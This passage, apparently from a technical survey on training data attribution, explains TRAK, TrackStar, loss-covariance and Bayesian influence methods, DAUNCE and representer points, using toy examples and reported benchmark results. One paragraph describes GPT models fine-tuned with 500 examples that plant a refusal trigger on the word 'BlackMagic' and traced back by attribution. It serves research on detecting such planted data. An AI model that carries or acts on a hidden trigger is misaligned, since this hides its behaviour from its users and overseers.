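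Normalisation also discards the size of the effect. Raising C's label by 0.001 gives C a tiny gradient with the same sign as Q's. Their cosine is then 1, the same as B's, although removing C would hardly move the line. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked examples from the 10,000 used to train a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model's probability for its original answer fell by 0.446 on average when the examples were ranked by dot product and by 0.279 when they were ranked by cosine. On film reviews the two measures did about equally well, with falls of 0.516 and 0.528 respectively.

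Park and colleagues found that a cosine version of TracIn had about the same LDS as the original. Normalisation can therefore remove outliers from the top of a list without improving predictions about random subsets. Barshan and colleagues point out that someone looking for faulty data may want to see those outliers.

### The factor 1 − p

The usual classification loss gives confidently fitted examples short gradients. Let p be the probability of the correct label, z its logit and S the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, so that p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S). The log-odds of the label are

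f = ln(p / (1 − p)) = z − ln S

Written in terms of f, the loss −ln p becomes ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Its derivative with respect to f is −e⁻ᶠ / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), which equals −(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of f

The factor 1 − p is 0.5 for an example with p = 0.5, 0.01 for p = 0.99 and 0.0001 for p = 0.9999. A mislabelled image with p = 0.01 has a factor of 0.99, which is 99 times that of a well-fitted image with p = 0.99. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient of f with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2, so nearly all the variation in the length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits comes from 1 − p. The length of the gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect each example's logits.

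The query's factor doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every score equally. But the loss is still a poor output to extrapolate. Suppose that removing some training examples lowers a query's log-odds from 5 to −5. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but extrapolating from its initial slope gives a rise of only 0.07. The log-odds don't flatten out like this. Park and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that a linear function of the training set predicts the log-odds well, and they use the log-odds as the output in their own method, TRAK.

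### TRAK

The log-odds have another advantage. The loss ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the loss of a logistic regression with two classes, for which statisticians already had a good formula for leave-one-out effects. TRAK reduces a neural network to this case in five steps:

1. Linearise the model by replacing the log-odds with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of f.
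2. Compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection. Call the result φ.
3. Compute the score φ_qᵀG⁻¹φₘ × (1 − pₘ), where G is the sum of φφᵀ over the training examples and pₘ is the probability of the training example's label.
4. Repeat with models trained on different random subsets, and average the results.
5. For tasks with many classes, shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

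Random projection works because random errors average out. If each entry of a vector r is +1 or −1 at random, multiplying r's dot products with two gradients gives, on average, the dot product of the gradients themselves. For the gradients (1, 1) and (3, 0), r = (1, 1) gives 2 × 3 = 6, and r = (1, −1) gives 0 × 3 = 0. Flipping both signs of r doesn't change the result, so the average over all four possible vectors is 3, the true dot product. With k random vectors, the typical error for two gradients of length 1 is roughly 1/√k, or about 0.016 for 4,000 vectors, however many parameters the model has.

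The matrix G, often called the gradient covariance, replaces the Hessian. If D and E were the only training examples, G would have 9 and 1 on its diagonal, as the Hessian did in that example, and the correction would favour E. The formula includes the factor 1 − pₘ again because the original model was trained on the ordinary loss, under which confidently fitted examples have little effect on training.

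Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on a network that classifies cats and dogs. The full method had an LDS of 0.499, which fell to 0.391 without 1 − pₘ and to 0.056 without the covariance correction. This is strong evidence that curvature matters for predicting the outputs of retrained models, even though ignoring it sometimes gives a similar ranking. Averaging over models also helped a lot, since a single model had an LDS of only 0.096. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 checkpoints from ten runs worked about as well as averaging over 100 independent models, with an LDS of 0.350 against 0.355.

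The table gives the LDS that Park and colleagues reported in 2023, with the number of models each method used in brackets.

| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet images | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

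The fairest comparison is between TRAK and TracIn on CIFAR-10, where both methods used 20 models. The influence functions covered only the last layer and relied on LiSSA, so their low scores are weak evidence about versions with better curvature estimates, such as EK-FAC. Datamodels can still outperform TRAK with enough retraining, and SOURCE and MAGIC have since outperformed it in direct comparisons.

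TRAK also did well at finding the most important training examples for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, Park and colleagues removed the 400 top-ranked training pairs and retrained the model. The normalised similarity between image and caption fell by 0.36 when they ranked the training pairs with TRAK, 0.11 when they ranked them by similarity and 0.04 when they used TracIn.

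### TrackStar: changes for language models

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model predicts every token, or piece of a word, in a passage. The passage's gradient combines the gradients of all these predictions, each with its own factor 1 − p. TRAK instead multiplies the passage's gradient by one factor based on the average p. Suppose a passage has two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.2. The correct factors are 0.001 and 0.8, but TRAK uses 0.4 for both, so the first token's gradient gets 400 times its correct weight.

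Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that this shortcut ruined TRAK's results on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, uses the gradient of the ordinary loss, which automatically applies the right factor to each token. When they applied the factor token by token, the loss, the log-odds and a logit gave similar results. Yu and colleagues, however, traced facts more accurately in smaller sets of documents when they left the factor out.

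TrackStar processes each gradient in four stages:

1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimizer already tracks during training. This corrects for curvature one parameter at a time. It has to come before the projection, which mixes the parameters together.
2. Project the gradient at random from two sides. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and TrackStar multiplies it by one small random matrix on the left and another on the right. Compressing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to 64 × 64 this way takes about half a million random numbers, while an ordinary projection would take 69 billion.
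3. Correct for the gradient covariance, using a weighted mix of the covariance of the training examples and that of the queries. The queries' share reduces the weight of directions that all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the result to length 1, so that the final dot product is a cosine.

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of each change by ranking 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 factual queries. The tail-patch scores are in percentage points and come from one training step on each top-ranked sentence. The mean reciprocal rank is the average, across queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed sentence that states the fact. It is 1 if such a sentence always ranks first.

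| Method | Tail-patch score | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | −0.02 | 0.001 |
| Dot product | +0.35 | 0.064 |
| Cosine | +0.65 | 0.266 |
| Cosine, optimizer correction | +0.71 | 0.300 |
| Cosine, covariance correction | +0.85 | 0.290 |
| Cosine, both corrections | +0.87 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar (both, with mixed covariance) | +0.90 | 0.365 |

Normalisation brought the largest gain in both columns. This is surprising for the tail-patch score, because it measures the effect of a single training step, which the dot product is supposed to estimate. Chang and colleagues suggest that normalisation removes noise. The optimizer may be another reason, since they used Adafactor, which in its standard form limits the size of each update, so a gradient ten times as long doesn't produce a step ten times as long.

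The gap was even wider in a ranking of all 365 million web passages in the model's training data. With the optimizer correction, the dot product had a tail-patch score of +0.04 and the cosine +1.95. The full method scored +2.11. Without normalisation, long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients add up over many tokens.

TrackStar uses only the final model, so it may miss what the model learned early in training. Its top-ranked passages were less likely to state the fact in question when that fact appeared in more than 10,000 passages than when it was less common. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to badly formed queries, but also suggest that the model learned these facts so early that their gradients had almost vanished by the end of training.

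## Covariance of losses across slightly different models

The dot product of two gradients predicts whether a small change in the parameters would move two losses the same way. It is also possible to make such changes and record what the losses do:

1. Make many models close to the trained one, by nudging its parameters at random or by training it a little further on random data.
2. Record the loss of every training example and every query on each model.
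3. Score each pair of example and query by the covariance of their losses across the models, or by the correlation.

This method measures how the query's loss and an example's loss vary together across models that all start from the same trained model. One set of models gives a score for every pair of query and example, without computing a gradient for each example or a curvature matrix. Datamodels also use many models, but they relate the query's loss to whether an example was in the training set, and they require training each model from scratch.

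The meaning of the scores depends on how the models are spread. If they are spread equally in all directions, the covariance is roughly a constant times the dot product of the gradients. The covariance estimates influence only if the models are spread further in directions that the training data constrains less.

### Why the covariance measures influence

A suitable distribution gives each parameter setting θ a probability proportional to exp(−F), where F is the total training loss. Raising the total loss by 1 makes a setting about 2.7 times less likely. If the loss is a negative log-probability and all settings were equally plausible before training, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

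As in the derivation of influence functions, let example m have weight w, so F contains the term w × ℓₘ, where ℓₘ is the loss on m. Let ℓ_q be the loss on the query, and let E denote the average over the distribution.

1. The expected query loss is E[ℓ_q] = N/Z, where N = ∫ ℓ_q exp(−F) dθ and Z = ∫ exp(−F) dθ.
2. The derivative of exp(−F) with respect to w is −ℓₘ exp(−F). Dividing by Z turns the integrals into averages, so N′/Z = −E[ℓ_q ℓₘ] and Z′/Z = −E[ℓₘ].
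3. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), which gives

dE[ℓ_q]/dw = −E[ℓ_q ℓₘ] + E[ℓ_q] E[ℓₘ] = −Cov(ℓ_q, ℓₘ)

Giving m more weight makes models that fit m badly less likely. If those models also tend to fit the query badly, the average query loss falls. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) differentiates the same kind of distribution as a little weight shifts from the whole dataset to one point. Models that fit the point better than they fit the average example then gain probability relative to the others.

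The identity is exact, and it requires neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian. It also holds if the query's loss is replaced with another output, such as a logit.

The classical influence function appears when the models stay close to a minimum. The distribution is then approximately normal, with covariance matrix H⁻¹, so the models spread widely where the curvature is low. If each loss changes in a straight line with the parameters, the covariance of the two losses is

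g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gₘ

which is the influence score. The next term comes from the curvature of the two losses. It equals ½ tr(H_q H⁻¹ Hₘ H⁻¹), where H_q and Hₘ are the Hessians of the two losses and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Because H grows in proportion to the number of training examples n, the classical term shrinks like 1/n and the curvature term like 1/n². With plenty of data and a well-behaved minimum, the covariance and the influence function therefore agree.

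### The three points under a spread of slopes

The toy model's total training loss is 1 + 3(θ − 2)², so exp(−F) is exactly a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/6. The table gives the two parts of each covariance. Its last column shows how much Q's expected loss would rise if we removed the point completely and recalculated the distribution.

| Point | Classical term | Curvature term | Covariance | Correlation | Exact effect of removal |
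|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | −12/72 | +1/72 | −11/72 = −0.153 | −0.85 | −0.163 |
| B (1, 3) | +12/72 | +1/72 | +13/72 = +0.181 | 1 | +0.237 |
| C (2, 4) | 0 | +4/72 | +1/18 = +0.056 | 0.28 | +0.167 |

C now counts as helpful, although leave-one-out and the influence function both gave it zero. Q's expected loss is half the squared gap between Q's label and the average prediction, plus half the variance of the slope. C doesn't change the average slope, but it reduces the variance from 1/2 to 1/6. The covariance captures only a third of C's full effect because, like the influence function, it extrapolates from a small change in weight.

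Crediting a point that the model already fits exactly makes sense only if a spread of models is the right thing to study, because the single best slope is the same with or without C.

In practice, the relevant spread of models is the one that training produces. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the distribution of a model's outputs over random training runs depends on the data. Its approach can find examples that change this distribution without changing its average. Covariance scores describe a shift in an average taken over exp(−F), not over training runs. How well they predict the effect of retraining depends on how similar exp(−F) is to the distribution of models that training produces.

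### The local Bayesian influence function

For a large network, exp(−F) covers a vast range of parameter settings, many of them far from the model that somebody wants to explain. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues keep the models near the trained parameters θ* by adding a penalty on distance. Each setting's probability is proportional to

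exp(−βF − (γ/2) × squared distance from θ*)

The constant γ sets the strength of the pull towards θ*, and β scales the training loss. The leading term of the covariance becomes g_qᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹gₘ, so γ acts as damping.

To draw models from this distribution, the method starts at θ* and repeats a noisy training step:

θ ← θ − (ε/2) × [β × (gradient of F) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise with variance ε

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of training examples and adds noise to each parameter update. The noise keeps the parameters from settling at a minimum. With very small steps and a long enough run, they visit each region in proportion to its probability. Each recorded step counts as one draw, for which the method computes the losses of all the training examples and queries of interest. Several separate runs, called chains, explore the neighbourhood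 better than one.

Kreer and colleagues use correlations instead of raw covariances to inspect individual results. For language models, they can compute a correlation for every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest correlations linked words to their translations ("She" and "elle"), numerals to their spellings ("3" and "three") and words to their synonyms. The fact that these pairs look sensible isn't evidence that the model learned one token from the other.

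Kreer and colleagues tested their scores by retraining ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They computed the scores from 400 draws near one trained model and compared them with scores from EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK and the dot product of gradients. They varied the number of images to score and the share of those images in each retraining subset, which ranged from 10% to 70%. For each setting they trained on 100 random subsets, and they repeated the experiment with five seeds.

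The covariance scores and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS). EK-FAC was slightly ahead on larger sets of images, within the margin of error, and the covariance scores were ahead on smaller ones. Both consistently did better than TRAK and the dot product. However, TRAK was run on only one model, and it relies heavily on averaging over several.

Three features of the experiment limit what it can show:

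- The LDS varied substantially between seeds, while most of the methods rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effects of single examples.
- The model that supplied the scores trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained models had only one.
- The usual LDS takes one query and ranks the subsets. The formula printed in the paper takes one subset and ranks the 10,000 queries. If the code does the same, a method could gain by identifying which images are hard, without knowing which training images matter to them.

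The results for text were weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a much smaller language model, on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the dot product of gradients and 0.110 for the covariance method. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings, so it probably overstates the method's performance. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

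### DAUNCE: further training with random pushes

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, create the spread by fine-tuning instead. For each new model, they choose a random subset of the training data and continue training from the original parameters θ₀ on a modified loss. Each example contributes

L(θ) − 2ξ × gᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where L is its ordinary loss, g is its gradient at θ₀, and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. On average 2ξ is 1, which would exactly cancel the slope of the example's loss at θ₀ and leave the model where it is. In any one draw the cancellation is imperfect, so each example gives the model a small random push along its own gradient.

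With all three toy points included, suppose ξ is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. C's value doesn't matter, because its gradient is zero. The minimum of the modified loss moves from 2 to 2.2. Swapping the two values would move it to 1.8. Repeating this with new random numbers gives many slopes scattered around 2, and the losses of B and Q rise and fall together across these slopes.

Curvature matters because the pushes move the model furthest in directions where the loss is flat. The covariance of the parameter changes is proportional to H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where G is the gradient covariance that TRAK also uses. If G is proportional to H, this reduces to a multiple of H⁻¹, and the covariance of two losses is again the influence score up to a constant. In the toy data, G is 2 and H is 6, which affects only the scale because there is one parameter. In a network with many parameters, proportionality is an assumption,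 and the ranking could change if it fails.

Pan and colleagues compared correlation and covariance using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, both for the main method and for variants that imitate other curvature matrices.

| Version | LDS with correlation | LDS with covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| Variant based on squared loss changes | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Variant modelled on TRAK | 0.109 | 0.081 |

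To a first approximation, correlation ranks examples the same way as RelatIF's curvature-corrected cosine. Pan and colleagues attribute correlation's better scores to outliers having less effect. The top-ranked images also looked more closely related to the query, but the gain in LDS was clear only for the variant modelled on TRAK.

The LDS comparison used 2,000 random half-size subsets and 10,000 queries. With 200 perturbed models, each trained for one pass through 30% of the data, DAUNCE scored higher than TRAK and LoGRA and about as high as EK-FAC. Pan and colleagues gave each baseline a single model and left out TRAK's averaging step. They therefore describe the comparison as one without ensembles, although DAUNCE's scores come from all 200 models.

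**Removal tests.** Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples. They ranked the training examples by their total score over a set of test questions that the models answered correctly, removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again with three seeds.

In the mathematics test, removing the 500 to 3,000 examples that DAUNCE chose consistently caused more of the 2,000 test questions to fail than removing those LoGRA chose. In the instruction test, DAUNCE was slightly behind at 5,000 removals and ahead at larger numbers, up to 17,500. Removing 17,500 of the 20,000 examples tests the order of nearly the whole dataset, including which examples should rank lowest. Because the scores were totals over many questions, neither test checks how well the methods explain single answers.

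Because DAUNCE needs only losses, it can work on a model whose parameters are secret if the owner offers fine-tuning and reports probabilities. The random pushes require gradients, so Pan and colleagues drop them and fine-tune on random subsets with the ordinary loss. Another version needs even less access, replacing fine-tuning with automatically optimized prompts. On CIFAR-10, working without gradients reduced the LDS only slightly.

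The paper's proof doesn't explain why that loss is so small, because it covers only the random pushes, and the version without gradients has only the random subsets. Randomly including or excluding an example gives it a weight of one or zero, so the subsets could produce a similar spread. Pan and colleagues also found that the pushes contributed little to the gradient during training, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the subsets even in the full method.

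They then applied DAUNCE to three of OpenAI's GPT models, using 50 perturbed versions of each. They had fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, 500 of which trained them to refuse whenever the word "BlackMagic" appeared. For queries that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included some of the 500. They showed this on selected queries and reported no success rate, and a text search for the trigger word would have found the same examples.

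### The loss kernel

Covariance can be computed for any two examples, whether or not they come from the training set. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same kind of sampler as the local Bayesian influence function to compute the covariance or correlation for every pair in a set of inputs. The resulting matrix shows which inputs depend on the same parameters.

If two tasks use separate parameters and the total loss is a sum of one part per task, the two sets of parameters vary independently and the tasks' losses have zero covariance. Adam and colleagues tested this with a small network that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and covariances within a task were much larger.

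They also computed correlations for 10,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception-v1 network. The images formed groups that matched WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed smaller groups among the animals. The network had not trained on these images, so none of them could have caused another's prediction. Adam and colleagues say the matrix shows "functional correlation, not causation".

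The covariance identity also holds when an example's weight is zero, so it still gives a narrower causal reading for such examples. The toy newcomer R (3, 9) has a covariance of 1.625 with Q, so Q's expected loss would initially fall by 1.625 per unit of weight as R's weight increased from zero.

### Influence that changes during training

Researchers can compute the covariance at any checkpoint, because the model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) uses this to study how an example's influence changes as a network learns in stages.

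Suppose that the distribution of models is split between an old way of solving a task and a new one, with a share p in the new one. The covariance then has two parts. One is the average of the covariances within each group of models. The other comes from the difference between the groups:

p(1 − p) × (change in the example's mean loss) × (change in the query's mean loss)

If the new solution lowers the example's mean loss by 2 and the query's by 1, this part of the covariance is 0.18 when p is 0.1 and 0.5 when p is 0.5, then shrinks as p approaches 1. Influence may therefore peak during a transition, and it can change sign if the new solution lowers one loss but raises the other.

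Lee, Smith and colleagues checked these predictions on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of various plants and animals. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helps the network with the sparrow while it is learning what animals have in common, and harms it once it has to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. They also left an example out for only a short part of training, which changed the query's loss most when the example was left out at the time its influence peaked.

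For Pythia language models, the correlations were averaged between types of token. Losses on tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the text became more positively correlated with one another after about 128 training steps. This correlation peaked at around 30,000 steps and then declined, in line with earlier research on when these models learn to continue repeated patterns. Losses on opening and closing brackets and similar marks were positively correlated very early in training, but the correlation soon became negative.

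In a small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the model began to learn them sped up the learning significantly more than doing so earlier, which supports the idea that timing matters. A method that adds up contributions over the whole training run, such as TracIn, could miss an example that helps early and harms later if the two effects cancel out.

### Sampler bias

The covariance identity is exact for the intended distribution, but SGLD only approximates that distribution. Even in the toy model, a step size of 0.1 makes the variance of the slope 18% too large, and a step size of 0.01 reduces the error to 1.5%.

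SGLD can make more serious errors on neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that its usual guarantees require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to distance. Even linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. For example, a loss of x⁴ has gradient 4x³, so from x = 10 a step of 0.01 times the gradient overshoots to −30, and the next step lands at 1,050.

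Samplers can still work well near a trained model, so Hitchcock and Hoogland tested them on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where they could calculate how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter was the most accurate of the common samplers. Kreer and colleagues also found that this version worked better over a wider range of settings. The benchmark doesn't measure covariances between losses, though, and linear networks are much simpler than language models.

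Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used the same kind of sampler on the language model Pythia-1B to estimate a different quantity. With the standard strength of pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the recorded losses came from models that behaved differently from the one under study. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the training loss had no effect on how the models spread.

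When the pull dominates the training loss, the covariance used for attribution becomes the dot product of gradients, plus sampling noise. By the leading-term formula, Kreer and colleagues' settings correspond to a damping on the average training loss of 50 for CIFAR-10 and about 63 for Pythia-14M. Differences between directions whose curvature is far below those values would have almost no effect on the formula's result. This may help explain why the covariance method did worse than the plain dot product on Pythia-14M.

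### Settings that change the question

For EK-FAC, a better approximation brings the score closer to a fixed target. In the Bayesian method, β and γ help define the target, so two perfect samplers with different settings would give different scores. To show how much this can matter, the table gives the toy model's exact correlations with Q's loss when the slope varies around 2 with different variances.

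| Variance of the slope | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 | −0.98 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1/6 | −0.85 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | +0.33 | 1 | 0.82 |

With a wide enough spread, even A appears to help Q, because most large changes to the slope make every prediction worse. Something similar may happen in networks. For a picture of a lemon, Kreer and colleagues' method scored images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Their method also found few strongly harmful images overall. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both methods may be right at different scales, since oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling one fruit from another.

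There is no established rule for choosing the settings. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the LDS was stable as long as the sampler discarded its first 100 steps and the losses had levelled off, but on Pythia-14M it was sensitive to the settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which estimates a related covariance, still chose its settings by trying many combinations and checking that the sampler behaved well. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), an estimate from the same kind of sampler changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, even though the trained model stayed the same.

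### Noise from few draws

When two losses are unrelated, their correlation measured across N independent models is typically off by about 1/√N. This error is 0.05 for the 400 draws in the CIFAR-10 test and 0.14 for DAUNCE's 50 versions of a GPT model. Errors are larger at the top of a ranking. With 400 independent draws, the highest correlation among 50,000 unrelated training images would be around 0.2 by chance. With 50 models and 5,000 unrelated examples, it would be around 0.5.

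Successive SGLD draws are correlated because each starts where the last one ended. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore recommends judging a run by its effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. In the toy model with a step size of 0.01, 400 successive draws estimate the variance of the slope only about as well as 12 independent ones. A step size of 0.1 raises the effective sample size to about 137 but also causes the 18% error in the variance.

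DAUNCE avoids this dependence by training each model separately, which takes more compute per model. Its LDS on CIFAR-10 rose quickly with the number of models and then levelled off. The curve that Pan and colleagues fitted reaches about 99% of its final value at 50 models. But the LDS depends little on the top few examples, whose order may take many more models to settle.

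## Similar examples as explanations, including examples never trained on

Loss covariance can score examples that a model never trained on, but it requires many versions of the model, while representation similarity requires only one. The user runs the query and every candidate through the trained model, records the internal activations, and ranks the candidates by how close their activations are to the query's. This requires no gradients, retraining or labels.

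### Choosing a layer and a measure

A network computes a new representation at every layer, so the user must pick one. Users often pick the last hidden layer, from which the model computes its logits. The user must also choose between the dot product, the cosine and the Euclidean distance. In the toy model, where the input x serves as the representation, the three measures give different rankings.

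| Example | Dot product with Q | Cosine | Distance from Q | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.18 |
| B (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.22 |
| C (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R (3, 9) | 3 | 1 | 2 | none to measure |

Among the training points, the dot product ranks C first because C has the largest input. Distance ranks A and B first. All three measures tie A with B because none of them uses the labels.

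In a trained classifier, the last layer partly makes up for this. Training pushes examples with different labels apart so that the final layer can separate them, so an example's neighbours mostly share its label. This can fail for mislabelled examples. If a network represents a dog photograph labelled "fish" much like other dogs, a similarity method will count it as support for predicting "dog", even though training on it pushed the model towards "fish".

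### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, give each similarity a signed weight, so that the weighted similarities add up exactly to the model's logit. Let f be an example's last-layer representation and W the final layer's weights, so that the logits are Wf. The derivation needs a penalty of λ times the squared length of W, added to the average loss over n training examples. It also needs training to have reached a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to W is zero:

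(1/n) × (sum of the examples' loss gradients) + 2λW = 0

Each example's gradient is the derivative of its loss with respect to its logits, times its representation. Solving for W therefore gives a weighted sum of the training representations, and multiplying by the query's representation gives

query's logit = sum over i of αᵢ × fᵢᵀf_q

αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (derivative of example i's loss with respect to its own logit)

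For the usual classification loss, αᵢ is (1 − p)/(2λn) for the logit of the example's own label, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. For any other class c, it is −p_c/(2λn), where p_c is the probability of that class. A similar example therefore raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others, and an example that the model fits confidently has little effect.

In the toy model, adding a penalty of θ² to the total loss lowers the slope from 2 to 1.5, so the prediction for Q is also 1.5. The table compares each point's representer value with its removal effect, which here means the prediction with the point minus the prediction after refitting without it.

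| Point | Value, penalty θ² | Removal effect | Value, penalty 0.005θ² | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | −0.25 | −0.07 | −99.7 | −0.20 |
| B (1, 3) | +0.75 | +0.21 | +100.3 | +0.20 |
| C (2, 4) | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1.3 | +0.01 |

The values add up to the prediction in both cases, apart from rounding. But they cannot be used to predict the effect of removing a point, because refitting changes the values of all the remaining points. They also depend heavily on the penalty. With the weak penalty, C drops from first place to second, and A and B get huge values that almost cancel. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula is undefined, because it divides by λ.

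Most networks that need explaining were not trained in this way. For these, Yeh and colleagues fit a new, penalized final layer to imitate the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the new layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The weights αᵢ then come from the difference between the original network's probabilities and the new layer's, and an example's label affects the weights only through what the original network learned from it.

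Yeh and colleagues used this version on a network that classified animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the training images that most suppressed the antelope logit included the same four pictures, which showed antelopes next to other animals but were labeled as the other animals. They suggest removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

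The 12 queries might also share four images because of a weakness in the method. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that it gives nearly identical lists to all queries that the model assigns to the same class. Such queries have similar last-layer representations, so the training examples' gradients determine the ranking. They also found that the top images changed with the strength of the penalty, which leaves it unclear whether the list explains the original network or the imitation.

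Their variant drops the penalty. It moves the final layer slightly away from its trained weights, to W*, and then writes the trained weights as one corrective step back:

W ≈ W* − (1/n) × sum over i of H⁻¹gᵢ

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss for the final layer, and gᵢ is example i's gradient, both evaluated at W*. Each example's contribution is an equal share of W* plus its own part of the step. In the toy model with θ* = 1.9, the contributions to Q's prediction are +0.48 for A, +0.82 for B and +0.70 for C, which add up to 2. A's contribution is positive only because it includes a third of 1.9. Without the equal shares, the contributions are −0.15, +0.18 and +0.07, close to the influence scores of −0.167, +0.167 and 0. The variant is in effect an influence function for the logit, restricted to the last layer.

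Sui and colleagues showed that the variant gave different lists for queries from the same class, and that the lists barely depended on how far the weights were moved from their trained values. In a search for deliberately flipped labels, the variant did up to 3% better than the original method and influence functions. That search scores each example against itself, so it doesn't test the lists for particular queries. Both versions also ignore everything the earlier layers learned from the examples, a drawback that *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out for the original.

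### Letting the neighbours decide

A different way to make the examples matter is to replace the final layer with a vote. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, call their version EBE-DNN. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network as usual, then freeze it.
2. Record every training image's representation at one chosen layer.
3. Find the k training images whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the query's.
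4. Predict the most common label among them, and give each a weight of 1/k.

The k images determine the answer by construction, and anyone can check one image's effect by recounting the vote without it. But the k images don't explain the representations, which the network learned from the whole training set.

Dong and colleagues tried all 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, an image network, on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the choice of k. On digits, the vote was more accurate than the network itself at every layer except the first. On CIFAR-10, it was as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15. For a picture of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, the middle layers retrieved cars of a similar shape, and some of the images retrieved by the last layers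 looked quite unlike the query.

The vote and the network can be equally accurate yet give different answers, or give the same answers for different reasons. In the toy model, Q's two nearest neighbours are A and B, whose average label of 2 matches the line's prediction. Removing A makes C a neighbour and raises the average to 3.5, while the refitted line predicts 2.2. The neighbours fully explain the vote but explain the original network only as far as it agrees with the vote. Deploying the vote as the actual classifier avoids this problem.

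### SimplEx: rebuilding a query from chosen examples

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, keep the original model and let the user choose the reference examples. Their method, SimplEx, looks for the mixture of reference representations that comes closest to the query's representation h:

h ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

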